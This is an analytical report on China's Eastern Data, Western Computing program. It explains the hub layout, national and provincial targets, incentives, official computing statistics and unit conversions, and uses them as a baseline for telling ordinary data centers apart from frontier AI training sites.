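# China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program as a baseline for reading data-center construction

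## What the program is and why it matters to analysts

Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算, *dongshu xisuan*) is a Chinese government program that steers the construction of data centers toward eight designated regions, or hubs. It is meant to shift some computing work from crowded eastern cities to inland areas with more land and cheaper electricity. Xinhua's *China approves mega project for greater computing power, digital future* (2022) reported the approval of the full layout in February 2022 and compared the program to China's earlier projects for moving water, gas and electricity between regions. State-owned and private companies build the data centers with state backing.

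The program also matters to analysts looking for signs of a frontier AI effort, meaning an attempt to train a model near the limit of current capability. Such training needs large halls, a large power supply and many thousands of specialized chips. From a road or a satellite, much of this looks like what China's cloud companies, telephone carriers and banks have been building in the hubs for years.

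### How the program came about

Companies were building large data centers in inland China before the program began. China Telecom, one of the three state carriers, was building a park in Guizhou in 2013. By 2020 its cloud arm had made Guizhou and Inner Mongolia its national bases for backup and offline analysis, according to Tianyi Cloud's *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022). In the month the program launched, China Electronics News (2022) already listed Alibaba sites in Zhangbei and Ulanqab and Huawei sites in Gui'an and Ulanqab.

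These places lacked customers. In April 2022, China Electronics News (2022) reported that under half of western racks were in use. A planning official at the State Information Center told Yang and He (2022), in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, that raising that share was one of the program's starting points. So part of the program's aim was to find customers for data centers that had already been built.

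*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces the program's name in official papers to March 2020 and its first pilot, in the Gansu city of Lanzhou, to that September. At the end of 2020, four central bodies issued guiding opinions on a nationwide data-center system (Huld, *Eastern Data, Western Computing*): the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planner; the Cyberspace Administration; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); and the National Energy Administration. A detailed scheme followed, dated May 24, 2021 and published two days later (Liu, 2021). Its title is *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, roughly "implementation plan for the computing hubs of the national integrated big-data-center system".

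The NDRC announced its approval of the hubs in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia in December 2021 and of the four hubs in more developed regions in February 2022, Data Center Dynamics reported.

Each hub contains one or two data-center zones, the areas that officials have set aside for large facilities. The table follows the list in Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告*, an index of "green computing" from Tsinghua University and a research center in Horinger. (The index ranks Horinger first, so its praise of local conditions deserves some discount.)

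| Hub | Data-center zone | Where the zone lies |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Huailai, Zhangbei and Xuanhua, in Hebei |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta demonstration zone | Qingpu (Shanghai), Wujiang (Suzhou), Jiashan (Jiaxing) |
| | Wuhu | Two districts of Wuhu, and Wuwei, in Anhui |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Shaoguan high-tech zone, in Guangdong |
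| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Two districts of Chengdu, and Jianyang |
| | Chongqing | Three areas of Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Gui'an New Area |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Horinger New Area (Hohhot) and the Jining park (Ulanqab) |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Xifeng district |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Zhongwei industrial park |

The program's zone names and east-west labels can mislead. Ulanqab, one of the busiest data-center cities in the country, is not listed among the ten zones because its Jining park counts as part of the Horinger zone, more than a hundred kilometers away. Official texts group Chengdu-Chongqing with the developed regions because of its population and demand, while Huld counts it as western, giving three eastern hubs and five western ones. A site in an "eastern" hub may also be on cold, windy grassland, as in Zhangbei, which takes Beijing's overflow and has an annual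 mean temperature of 2.6 °C.

### Why the work can move, and which work

At the end of 2021, the eastern provinces held nearly 80% of China's data-center racks, according to Sixth Tone's *Five Things to Know About China’s Mega East-West Data Center Plan* (2022). They also had most of the users, but were running short of land and energy for more data centers. The inland provinces have both, and several have a climate that makes cooling easier. A data center turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and in a cold place, fans can cool it with outside air instead of refrigeration. Li and colleagues report that Zhangbei can do this on more than 300 days a year. China Electronics News (2022) gives Ulanqab's mean temperature as 4.3 °C. Data centers in Horinger paid about 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2023, which Li and colleagues say was the lowest price in the country.

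Moving a server a thousand kilometers from its users adds delay, so the planners divided the work by how much delay it can tolerate. Under the 2021 hub plan, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia give priority to less urgent work such as background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. Zones near the eastern users handle industrial networks, finance, telemedicine, video calls and AI inference, with one-way network delay limited to about 20 milliseconds. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) reported that even there, data centers would gradually move out of the largest cities.

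The official division of workloads between regions is an order of preference. Li and colleagues put the delay between Horinger and Beijing at around 10 milliseconds, which is good enough for most live services. An Inner Mongolian site may therefore serve Beijing's users in real time, despite the official division.

Model training appears in neither list. At an industry conference in April 2022, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering placed training among the jobs suited to the west, along with log analysis and rendering, and left inference in the east. This makes technical sense because a training run has no user waiting for a response. The delay that matters is between its own chips, which depends on the wiring inside the site. By June 2024, officials had also included training. The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) lists storage, computing and training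 as three separate uses for eastern work that moves west.

### What goes on inside, and how to measure it

Storage means keeping files and backups on disks or tape, which takes few processors and modest power. Ordinary cloud service rents out processor-based servers for uses such as websites, payments and databases. AI inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It uses accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI), but each request is a small job, so an operator can spread the load over many sites. AI training means creating the model. Thousands of accelerators work on one job for weeks or months and exchange results continually, so they need a very fast network between them.

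Inference and training are easy to confuse in reports. Hanso writes that the program facilitates both for DeepSeek, but his evidence is a local notice that a DeepSeek model had launched on the Wuhu zone's computers. The notice supports the claim about inference but doesn't show where DeepSeek trained the model.

Official categories also reveal little about what a data center is used for. Chinese statistics separate general-purpose computing, done on ordinary processors, from intelligent computing, done on accelerators, and MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* treats intelligent computing as its own category. The Beijing government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data-center terms, defines an intelligent computing center by its chips and includes model development, training and inference among its uses.

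Data-center size can be measured in several units. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers. Racks differ widely in power, so Chinese planners convert them into standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. Rack occupancy is the share of racks with equipment in them. Compute utilization is the share of installed computing capacity that is doing work, and it can be low even when all the racks are occupied. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the site's total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's electricity use, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and losses add 20 percent to what the equipment uses.

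A site in Zhangbei that serves Alibaba shows how these measures relate. Li and colleagues report that it has two buildings, 3,000 cabinets, 37 megawatts of IT load and an annual PUE below 1.2. The IT load averages about 12 kilowatts per cabinet. At 2.5 kilowatts per standard rack, the same load equals 14,800 standard racks, nearly five times the actual number of cabinets. Including cooling and losses, the site draws at most about 44 megawatts.

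The common unit of AI capacity is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed at a stated numerical precision. The precision is essential because an H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but about 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. One exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second, therefore equals about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 15,000 at 32-bit. Chinese sources use both. In the figures that Hanso compiled, Zhangjiakou's capacity is given at 32-bit precision and Ningxia's at 16-bit, and several other entries don't state a precision. An H100-equivalent measures only peak speed, and a thousand H100s in scattered halls without a fast network cannot do the training work of a thousand in one hall.

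### Two meanings of "cluster"

In Chinese planning, a data center cluster (数据中心集群) is a geographic area, labeled a "data-center zone" in the table above. In AI, a cluster is a group of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Chinese uses 集群 for both, and English translations keep the ambiguity. At the end of 2023, nobody could run one training job across the Horinger cluster, which consisted of 16 operating data-center projects in two cities, including disaster-recovery centers for state banks and facilities for Apple, Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou.

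A single document can use "cluster" in both senses. The Chongqing government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) uses it for the city's data-center zone and, a few lines later, for a planned installation of ten thousand or more AI chips at a computing base in Xinjiang. A reader who adds up "cluster capacity" from such texts may mistake a zone's total capacity for that of a single supercomputer. From here on, this report therefore uses "data-center zone" for the territory and "accelerator cluster" for the machine.

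### Three explanations for one building

In late 2024 a planning committee in Horinger New Area approved the design of a complex for Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) describes a first phase of four data-center buildings, a 110-kilovolt substation and 100 megawatts of rack power, or 40,000 standard racks. ByteDance rents out cloud servers and also trains its own AI models, and the floor plan alone doesn't show which business will occupy the halls.

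An analyst looking at a large, windowless complex like this, with no known tenant, has three explanations to consider. It may be an ordinary data center of the kind the program encourages, built for storage, cloud services or rented computing. A commercial laboratory may be preparing it as a frontier training site, able to train a model near the limit of current capability either on its own or as the main part of a linked group. Or it may belong to a crash program, a state-directed effort that overrides commercial priorities to reach advanced AI quickly.

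These explanations can overlap. A laboratory can rent halls in a data-center zone and get the same cheap power as a bank, so membership in the program does not rule out frontier training. State involvement is also a poor guide to a crash program. Official approval, a remote location, a dedicated substation and a local government eager to supply land are normal in the hubs, though they would look like mobilization in many other countries. China Electronics News summed up the program as planning plus guidance, in which the state plans where data centers should go and then has to persuade companies that they will not lose money by following the plan. The state would not need to persuade them in a crash program.

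Size is also weak evidence. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported that Huawei broke ground in October 2023 on a 398-hectare cloud campus in Horinger, with room planned for more than a million servers. (Despite the headline, the text describes a groundbreaking. "Launches" in the Volcano Engine headline likewise refers to an approved design.) China Mobile's campus in Hohhot is planned to hold 204,000 standard racks, which would mean about 510 megawatts of IT power at 2.5 kilowatts per rack. By mid-2024 it had 108 tenants, made up of government and Party bodies, military units, financial institutions and internet companies.

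The program gives analysts a baseline, the amount and kind of building to expect if nothing unusual is happening. They can use it to judge whether an observation is diagnostic, meaning more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that two in every hundred new complexes in the hubs are frontier training sites, and that every large complex of any kind has its own substation. Then a photograph of a substation would leave the chance that the site is a frontier training site at two in a hundred. If some other feature were ten times as common at frontier training sites as at the rest, finding it would raise the chance to about 17 in a hundred, which would be a good reason to keep looking but far from enough to identify the site.

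## Planning documents: what the state asked for

The program's rules make several other features almost as common in the hubs as substations. Officials have published most of these rules, so an analyst can work out in advance what an ordinary site should look like. National agencies set the targets and choose the preferred locations. Provinces and cities then carry out the targets through land prices, power contracts and permits.

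### National targets, 2021 to 2025

The 2021 hub plan, which Liu identifies as NDRC document 709 of that year, is mainly about location. Under the plan, large and very large data centers should in principle go to regions rich in renewable energy. Cross-province hubs could start with at most two data-center zones, and single-province hubs with one. The planners also warned against a rush of building that would exceed demand.

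The plan limits one-way delay to 20 milliseconds for the zones and 10 milliseconds for data centers inside cities, which serve uses such as high-frequency trading and connected vehicles. (Huld applies the 10-millisecond limit to individual data centers, but the Chinese text applies it only to urban ones.) Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so 20 milliseconds allows about 4,000 kilometers of cable, minus what detours and equipment use up. Distance alone therefore rules out few inland sites. In June 2026, an NDRC spokesman said that 145 trunk cables had brought the delay between hubs, and from every province to the hubs, under 20 milliseconds, according to China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026).

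The 2021 plan has no figures for PUE or rack occupancy. The approval letters of February 2022 added them. For the four hubs in more developed regions, Huld reports a PUE below 1.25 and an average "availability rate" of at least 65 percent. The second target was very likely for rack occupancy, to guard against empty halls. "Availability rate" is probably a mistranslation of 上架率, the term for rack occupancy in the Beijing government's glossary. Huld explains it as the degree to which a data center is operational and accessible, but a 65 percent target in that sense would allow a data center to be down for four months of the year.

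In December 2023, five authorities, including the NDRC and the new National Data Administration, issued implementing opinions on the program (NDRC document 1779 of 2023). The South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* described a goal for the hubs to supply most of the country's computing power by 2025, with at least 80 percent green energy. The official summary, Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023), refers to *new* computing power. The difference is large because the hubs could take most of each year's additions while most installed capacity stayed elsewhere.

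*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a national action plan of July 2024 on energy use in data centers, gives the exact figures. The 60 percent share applies only to new computing, and the 80 percent green-power share applies only to new data centers in the hubs.

| Target | Figure | Where it applies | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way network delay | Within 20 ms | Data-center zones | 2021 hub plan |
| | Within 10 ms | Data centers inside cities | 2021 hub plan |
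| PUE | Below 1.25 | Four hubs in more developed regions | 2022 letters |
| | No higher than 1.2 | All hubs, by end of 2025 | 2024 action plan |
| | No higher than 1.25 | New or expanded large sites in general, by end of 2025 | 2024 action plan |
| | Below 1.5 | National average, by end of 2025 | 2024 action plan |
| Rack occupancy | At least 65% | Four hubs in more developed regions | 2022 letters |
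| | At least 60% | National average, by end of 2025 | 2024 action plan |
| Hubs' share of new computing | Over 60% | Whole country, by end of 2025 | 2024 action plan |
| Renewable power | Over 80% | New data centers in hubs, by end of 2025 | 2024 action plan |

The 2024 plan put eastern and western hubs under the same PUE ceiling of 1.2. Inner Mongolia had adopted that limit for its own new sites a month earlier. A ceiling this low favors cold climates, and the national agencies promote liquid cooling as a way to reach it. Liquid cooling is common in dense AI halls, but operators in the hubs have a regulatory reason to install it whatever the servers are used for.

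Gansu and Inner Mongolia both define a "large" data center as one with at least 3,000 standard racks, which is only 7.5 megawatts of IT power. The first phase of the Volcano Engine complex in Horinger is 13 times that size. The rules for large data centers therefore cover almost any site big enough to interest someone looking for frontier training, along with many smaller ones.

### Land, power and vouchers

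Gansu's measures of August 2022, *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点（甘肃）建设运营的若干措施*, illustrate what a western province offers. For priority projects in the Qingyang zone, officials could set the floor price of land at 70 percent of the national minimum for industrial land, as long as the price covered costs. The province promised quick land approval and direct network routes to the eastern hubs. Until the end of 2025, data companies would pay no capacity charge, the part of an electricity bill that depends on the size of the connection or on peak demand. Qualifying firms would pay corporate income tax at 15 percent. In principle, city and county governments were not to offer favorable land or tax terms to new data centers outside the Qingyang zone.

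Energy quotas also encourage companies to build inland. Local governments work under limits on energy use, and a new data center needs a share of the energy still available under them. In *关于支持新建数据中心项目用能指标的通知* (2021), Shanghai's economy and informatization commission listed new projects that would receive quotas. The first five each had 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts. A company that wanted 100 megawatts at one site had good reason to look inland, whether it planned to store bank records or train a model. In Gansu, provincial and city officials gave projects in the Qingyang zone priority for quotas, while developers outside it had to rely on local allowances.

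Inner Mongolia's measures of June 2024 rely on what officials call "window guidance", informal instructions to applicants. Large new sites should go into the Horinger zone, and those that go elsewhere lose the region's support. AI projects that cost at least 10 billion yuan and have more than 10,000 petaflops of computing capacity will also receive an allotment of wind or solar capacity. The measures do not specify a numerical precision, but at 16-bit precision the computing threshold would be about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A new wind farm linked to a very large AI site may therefore be a standard reward for the site's size.

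Developers can meet the 80 percent renewable-power requirement in several ways. The energy administration's 2026 report, as summarized in am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度*, lists power trading within and between provinces, direct lines from wind and solar plants, and schemes that combine generation, storage and consumption. A company can also buy green certificates, which require no new power line. Whether a data center has solar panels next to it therefore depends on how its owner chose to comply. In Ningxia, generation and storage near the data center are close to a standard design. *数据中心集群算电协同供配电系统建设规范* (2024), a technical standard from the region's telecommunications society, combines the main grid with microgrids, wind, solar and storage in the data-center zone.

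The central government has since pushed harder for direct links between renewable power and data centers. In June 2026, the NDRC and the energy administration encouraged these links in a blueprint, according to The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026). In July, they required developers to plan new data centers together with renewable projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

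Other incentives go to customers, including computing vouchers, which lower the price of rented computing. Inner Mongolia's voucher is a rebate. Buyers who spend more than 1 million yuan a year through the Horinger zone's public platform get 30 percent back, up to 2 million yuan, a cap they reach at about 6.7 million yuan of spending. That is useful to a university or a small software company but trivial to a laboratory that needs thousands of accelerators for months. The voucher is better evidence of officials trying to find users for rental machines than of preparations for a frontier model.

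### Central approval before construction

By 2026 officials were worried about overbuilding. In July, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble in which some major cities were losing new data-center investment to towns and counties. The 2024 action plan already included one limit on building. A city should in principle plan no new zones or large sites if its data centers had been running for more than a year and its overall rack occupancy was below 50 percent.

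Large projects now also need national approval before construction can begin, according to BloombergNEF, an energy research firm cited in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. The article does not give the size threshold, and no official text has surfaced to confirm the rule. The approval requirement is meant to stop speculative and duplicate projects. If BloombergNEF is right, central permits will soon be routine for large projects. Under a crash program, planners would have reason to waive this check for the sites they cared about.

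Under the 2024 plan, local governments should speed up energy reviews and secure power for computing centers in the "national layout" for major AI capacity, provided the projects fit industrial and location policy. The plan lists no sites in this category, so it is unclear whether this faster route serves frontier laboratories, public research centers or rented computing. Evidence that a site had used the faster route would tell an analyst more than evidence of central approval, although even this route is part of a published policy.

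Officials describe the program as commercial. At the June 2026 briefing, the NDRC spokesman said market forces would play the decisive role, with the government coordinating and guiding. Officials might say this even if it weren't true, so the statement is weak evidence. The limits on construction are better evidence, because they slow projects that local governments want.

### Domestic chips in state-funded sites

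The preference for Chinese technology is older than the AI boom. The 2021 hub plan called for large-scale use of server chips, operating systems and databases as part of a drive for technological self-reliance. Reuters reported a much stricter rule in November 2025, citing unnamed sources. Regulators had told new data-center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on projects further along case by case.

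The same month, the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased power subsidies for large data centers that ran on domestic chips, in some cases halving their electricity bills. Technology companies had complained about higher running costs, because Chinese chips used more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither came with an official text, so some details are unclear, such as whether discounted land counts as state funding.

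The state may soon own much more of the capacity. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров* relays a June 2026 Bloomberg report on a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, and at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from domestic suppliers, above all Huawei. Officials were still at an early stage and could change the details. The stated uses were in health care, transport and city management. The 2 trillion yuan excluded spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

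An ordinary publicly funded site should therefore have Chinese chips and a state carrier's name on the gate. Foreign chips there would now be more surprising than Chinese ones. The reported ban does not cover a private laboratory that pays for its own data center, though cheaper electricity may still give it a reason to use Chinese chips.

### How Chongqing translated the policy

Chongqing's June 2026 plan sets a target of 100,000 petaflops of "schedulable" intelligent computing by 2027, up from 30,000 in 2025. At 16-bit precision, which the plan does not specify, that would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. An earlier draft, the Chongqing big-data bureau's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, defined the figure as the total of all AI computing that the hub dispatches centrally, so it would not be one machine. Under the final plan, there would be ten computing operators by 2027.

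Some of the capacity would be in Xinjiang, in the far northwest, rather than in Chongqing. Chongqing is short of cheap renewable power, which Xinjiang has in abundance, so the city plans to support companies that build a computing base there and to connect the base to Chongqing over two separate fiber routes. Xinjiang, unlike Chongqing, is not part of any of the eight hubs, but under the draft's definition a data center there could count toward Chongqing's target once the city's platform could send work to it.

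The Xinjiang base is to have a cluster of ten thousand or more accelerator chips, which the planners call a "token factory", after the small units of text that language models process. The term suggests a business built on inference, though the plan also mentions training for specialized industrial models and city services. The cluster's size alone doesn't indicate a frontier training site, because clusters this large are no longer rare. The energy administration counted 42 AI computing centers with more than ten thousand chips each in 2025, am730 reported.

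Chongqing plans the usual support for customers. The city will expand its vouchers and link them to loans, and it wants the number of companies using computing services to grow from 2,000 to 10,000 in two years. It interprets the energy rules more loosely. The plan repeats the 80 percent renewable share for new data centers, but it records a PUE of 1.3 for new sites in 2025 and sets targets of 1.25 for 2026 and 1.2 for 2027. The national ceiling for hub projects was 1.2 by the end of 2025. Chongqing's figure may include sites outside its zone, where the national limit was 1.25, but 1.3 exceeds both limits.

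The city also lowered its computing target before anything was built. The draft set a target of 110,000 petaflops for 2027, and the final plan reduced it to 100,000. Anyone who had counted the draft target as future capacity would have included 10,000 petaflops that the city later dropped.

### Features that the rules produce

Some of these features come from incentives, and others, most clearly substations, come simply from the size of a modern data center. In 2025 Datong's city environment bureau gave routine approval, in *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复*, to a 220-kilovolt substation for the second phase of a company's computing center in Shanxi province, outside the hubs. The substation has three transformers, one of them a spare. The two in service can carry 300 megavolt-amperes, enough for a load of somewhat under 300 megawatts. Two new lines, 10 and 35 kilometers long, connect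 it to the grid.

Officials publicize computing centers just as routinely. Zhao's *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* (2026) reports that at a July 2026 press conference, an NDRC spokesman singled out a state-led computing center in Zhengzhou, which is also outside the hubs and has tens of thousands of domestic AI chips in operation. The center serves scientific and engineering users through a shared national network. Officials presented it, alongside water and power projects, as a success for the government's infrastructure program.

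| Visible feature | Why an ordinary site would have it |
|---|---|
| Remote inland location | National planners steer large sites toward renewable energy, and eastern cities ration power |
| Wind or solar links | New hub sites need over 80% renewable power, and officials encourage direct lines |
| New high-voltage substation | Any site of this size needs one, as in Datong |
| Cheap state land and quick permits | Western governments offer both to data centers in their zones |
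| State-carrier ownership | Carriers built large inland parks before the program and would run most of the proposed national network |
| Domestic AI chips | Reported rules require them in state-funded sites, and some provinces subsidize their power |
| Liquid cooling | It helps an operator meet the PUE ceiling of 1.2 |
| Central approval | Large projects reportedly need it before construction |
| Official ceremony or praise | Officials publicize projects as progress toward their targets |

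A frontier training site may also have any of these features. Finding several of them together adds little evidence of one, because being located in a hub can explain most of them.

### Relabeled and missing projects

Funding rules give companies and local governments a reason to describe their projects as part of the program. In March 2022, weeks after the launch, Tianyi Cloud presented China Telecom's existing network as a close match for the new hubs and cited its much older Guizhou park as an early example of the program in practice. The park did not have to change to be described this way. Gansu's officials apparently expected more serious abuses, since they required developers to promise not to split projects or register sham ones. By splitting a project, a developer could keep each part below 3,000 standard racks and avoid the rules for large sites.

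Conversely, a real site may not appear in the plans. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a 2025 national plan for connecting public computing resources, sets a target of basic standardized connection across the country by 2028. In its call for partners, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), Shanghai asked suppliers who joined its platform to report the type and scale of their computing, but companies could choose whether to apply. The national monitoring platform covers about 70 percent of China's AI computing, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). The other 30 percent could include private laboratories, company clusters that have not yet connected and, conceivably, secret state facilities, and a site's absence from the platform does not show which of these it is.

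Planners running a secret program would have no reason to publish its targets or offer vouchers for its machines, so an analyst would find no mention of one in the planning documents whether or not it existed. The documents can also omit openly commercial frontier sites. The Star reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and Z.ai, two leading Chinese AI laboratories, were building data centers of a gigawatt or more in the north and northwest. The national plans name neither company, though the rules for large data centers apply to both.

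## Official statistics and reports of idle capacity

Official statistics come closer to what companies have built than plans do, since plans record what officials wanted. But the national totals are now so large that almost any single site could go unnoticed in them. Some Chinese laboratories may still be short of computing power, even though Chinese newspapers describe much of this capacity as idle. An analyst needs to do some arithmetic and check definitions before using either the totals or the reports of idleness.

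### Who counts, and in what units

The National Data Administration published the latest totals in a June 2026 report. It counted more than 13.73 million standard racks in operating facilities at the end of 2025. It also counted 1.59 million petaflops of intelligent computing and 42 accelerator clusters of ten thousand chips or more, the same number of clusters that the energy administration reported. Xinhua's summary of the report specifies 16-bit precision for the petaflops. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English version from the state trade-promotion body CCPIT, omits the precision, so its readers cannot convert the figure into a number of chips.

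The same figure of 1.59 million had already appeared in a national survey of data resources in April 2026, as Liu Yuanyuan (2026) reported in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*. The two documents probably share one count, so their agreement does not confirm the figure.

Some of the official data come from the national monitoring platform. In December 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reported that officials could monitor 857,000 petaflops through it, about 54 percent of the year-end total. Data on the rest must have come from another source, such as company returns or estimates, which the published summaries do not identify.

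The figures for earlier years come from several bodies. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives total computing capacity for 2024. Gu (2025) reported an estimate of AI capacity alone by the market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. Digital China Summit (2025) reported a figure from MIIT for the first quarter of 2025, and Fan (2025), in *Data sector to see leapfrog development*, gave a figure for mid-2025. The table uses exaflops, each equal to 1,000 petaflops.

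| Date | Exaflops | What the figure covers | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 280 | All computing | 32-bit | National Data Administration |
| 2024 | 725 | Intelligent computing | Not stated | IDC and Inspur, in Gu |
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | Intelligent computing | Not stated | MIIT, in Digital China Summit |
| Mid-2025 | About 780 | Intelligent computing | Not stated | Fan |
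| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent computing | 16-bit | National Data Administration, in Xinhua |

These rows do not form a single series. The last figure is almost six times the first, from a year earlier, but the two differ in both coverage and precision, so their ratio does not measure how much Chinese computing grew.

MIIT described its 748 exaflops as 35 percent of the country's total computing power, which would put the total at about 2,140 exaflops. Three months earlier, the National Data Administration had counted only 280. The most likely explanation is that the ministry calculated the percentage at 32-bit precision and the 748 exaflops at 16-bit. In that case, AI chips would supply about 98 of the 280 exaflops at 32-bit, and their 16-bit rating would be 7.6 times as high. The ratio is about 15 for an H100 and lower for some other accelerators, so 7.6 is believable for a mixed stock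 of chips.

The jump in the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. Official intelligent computing capacity grew by about 4 percent between the first quarter and the middle of the year, then doubled in six months. If the increase were all new hardware, Chinese companies would have installed the equivalent of about 820,000 H100s in half a year.

IDC's spending estimates make this doubtful. Its figures for 2024 and its forecast for 2025 imply spending of roughly $62 million to $83 million per added exaflop. At those rates, 810 more exaflops would have cost $50 billion to $67 billion, or about 1.9 to 2.6 times the $25.9 billion that IDC forecast for all of 2025. Wider coverage or a change in precision would more easily explain much of the jump. No official explanation has surfaced, and an analyst should not treat the doubling as evidence of a sudden mobilization.

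Investment figures are even less comparable. In the first half of 2022, builders in Qingyang started seven projects with a total planned investment of 1.976 billion yuan, according to Yang and He. Hohhot's program for 2026 has 90 information-technology projects worth 200 billion yuan. Both figures are budgets, which companies may spend over several years or never spend in full. The Hohhot list also covers the wider technology industry. Adding up such announcements would greatly overstate what the hubs have received.

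### Racks and electricity

At 2.5 kilowatts each, 13.73 million standard racks have a nominal IT power capacity of about 34 gigawatts. The racks are in operating facilities, but some may be empty, and equipment rarely draws its full rated power.

Electricity use gives a rough check. Chinese data centers reportedly used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, although the origin of that estimate is unclear. The average draw would be about 19 gigawatts, including cooling and electrical losses. Dividing by 1.34, the average PUE that the National Data Administration gives for the largest facilities, leaves about 14.5 gigawatts for the computing equipment. The true figure is probably a little lower because smaller sites are usually less efficient.

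On these numbers, the equipment drew about 42 percent of the racks' rated capacity. This does not mean that 58 percent of Chinese computing was idle, because some racks may have been empty. If 60 percent of racks held equipment, which was the national target for 2025, those racks would have a rated capacity of about 20.6 gigawatts, and their equipment would be drawing 70 percent of it on average, a normal load for working servers. The rack count is also from the end of the year, while the electricity figure covers all twelve months, so new racks that had barely begun to operate count fully toward capacity but add little to electricity use.

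The national figure for electricity use is too coarse to reveal a frontier site. The 100-megawatt first phase of the Volcano Engine complex in Horinger is 0.3 percent of the 34 gigawatts. Even a site that drew a gigawatt all year would use only 8.8 terawatt-hours, about 5 percent of the national figure, and the uncertainty in that figure may well be larger.

The proportion will shrink further if demand forecasts are right. Dagong Credit (2026), a Chinese rating agency, cites a scenario of explosive AI growth in which computing centers use more than 700 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 5.3 percent of China's electricity. That is an average of about 80 gigawatts.

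### Converting petaflops into chips

The official figure of 1.59 million petaflops is the sum of the peak speeds of all the counted AI chips. It is equivalent to between under 1 million and 24 million H100s, depending on the numerical precision used.

| If the petaflops are at | Peak speed of one H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit precision | About 1,980 teraflops | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit precision | About 990 teraflops | 1.6 million |
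| 32-bit precision | About 67 teraflops | 24 million |

The official count is at 16-bit precision, so 1.6 million is the right starting point, but it could be too high. Chip makers often advertise a doubled speed that applies only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern, and most training cannot use it. If operators reported those speeds, the true equivalent might be closer to 0.8 million.

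The 32-bit result is useful for catching mistakes. An estimate that China has tens of millions of H100-equivalents almost certainly comes from dividing a 16-bit total by a 32-bit chip speed. The reverse error makes a local center look 15 times too small. It can happen when an analyst assumes that a city's announced capacity is measured at 16-bit precision, which is normal for AI work, but the city counted at 32-bit.

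### A total is not a machine

The 1.6 million H100-equivalents are spread across many owners and more than a thousand facilities, some of them tiny. In a newspaper page of local reports, Lian (2026) and others describe a 232-petaflop center in Meishan, Sichuan, that a satellite company uses to check the condition of farmland. In Taizhou, on the east coast, a center with chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon offers 400 petaflops to local manufacturers. At 16-bit precision, the two centers equal about 230 and 400 H100s, respectively. Twenty-five centers like Taizhou's would match the peak speed of one cluster of ten thousand H100s, but they could not do the cluster's work because their chips would be in different cities.

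The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, makes a similar distinction. Its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) assigns the pretraining of large foundation models to clusters of ten thousand high-end chips. It describes centers of a few hundred petaflops as suitable for running models, and for training or fine-tuning small ones of up to about ten billion parameters. These centers add to the national total but are too small to train a frontier model.

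The total also includes different kinds of chips that are not interchangeable. Chinese operators use accelerators from Huawei, Hygon, Cambricon and Biren alongside Nvidia's, and each family has its own software. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026年)* (2026) describes high costs for rewriting code to move a model from one family to another. A laboratory with a model built for Nvidia chips would have to adapt its code before using idle Cambricon chips.

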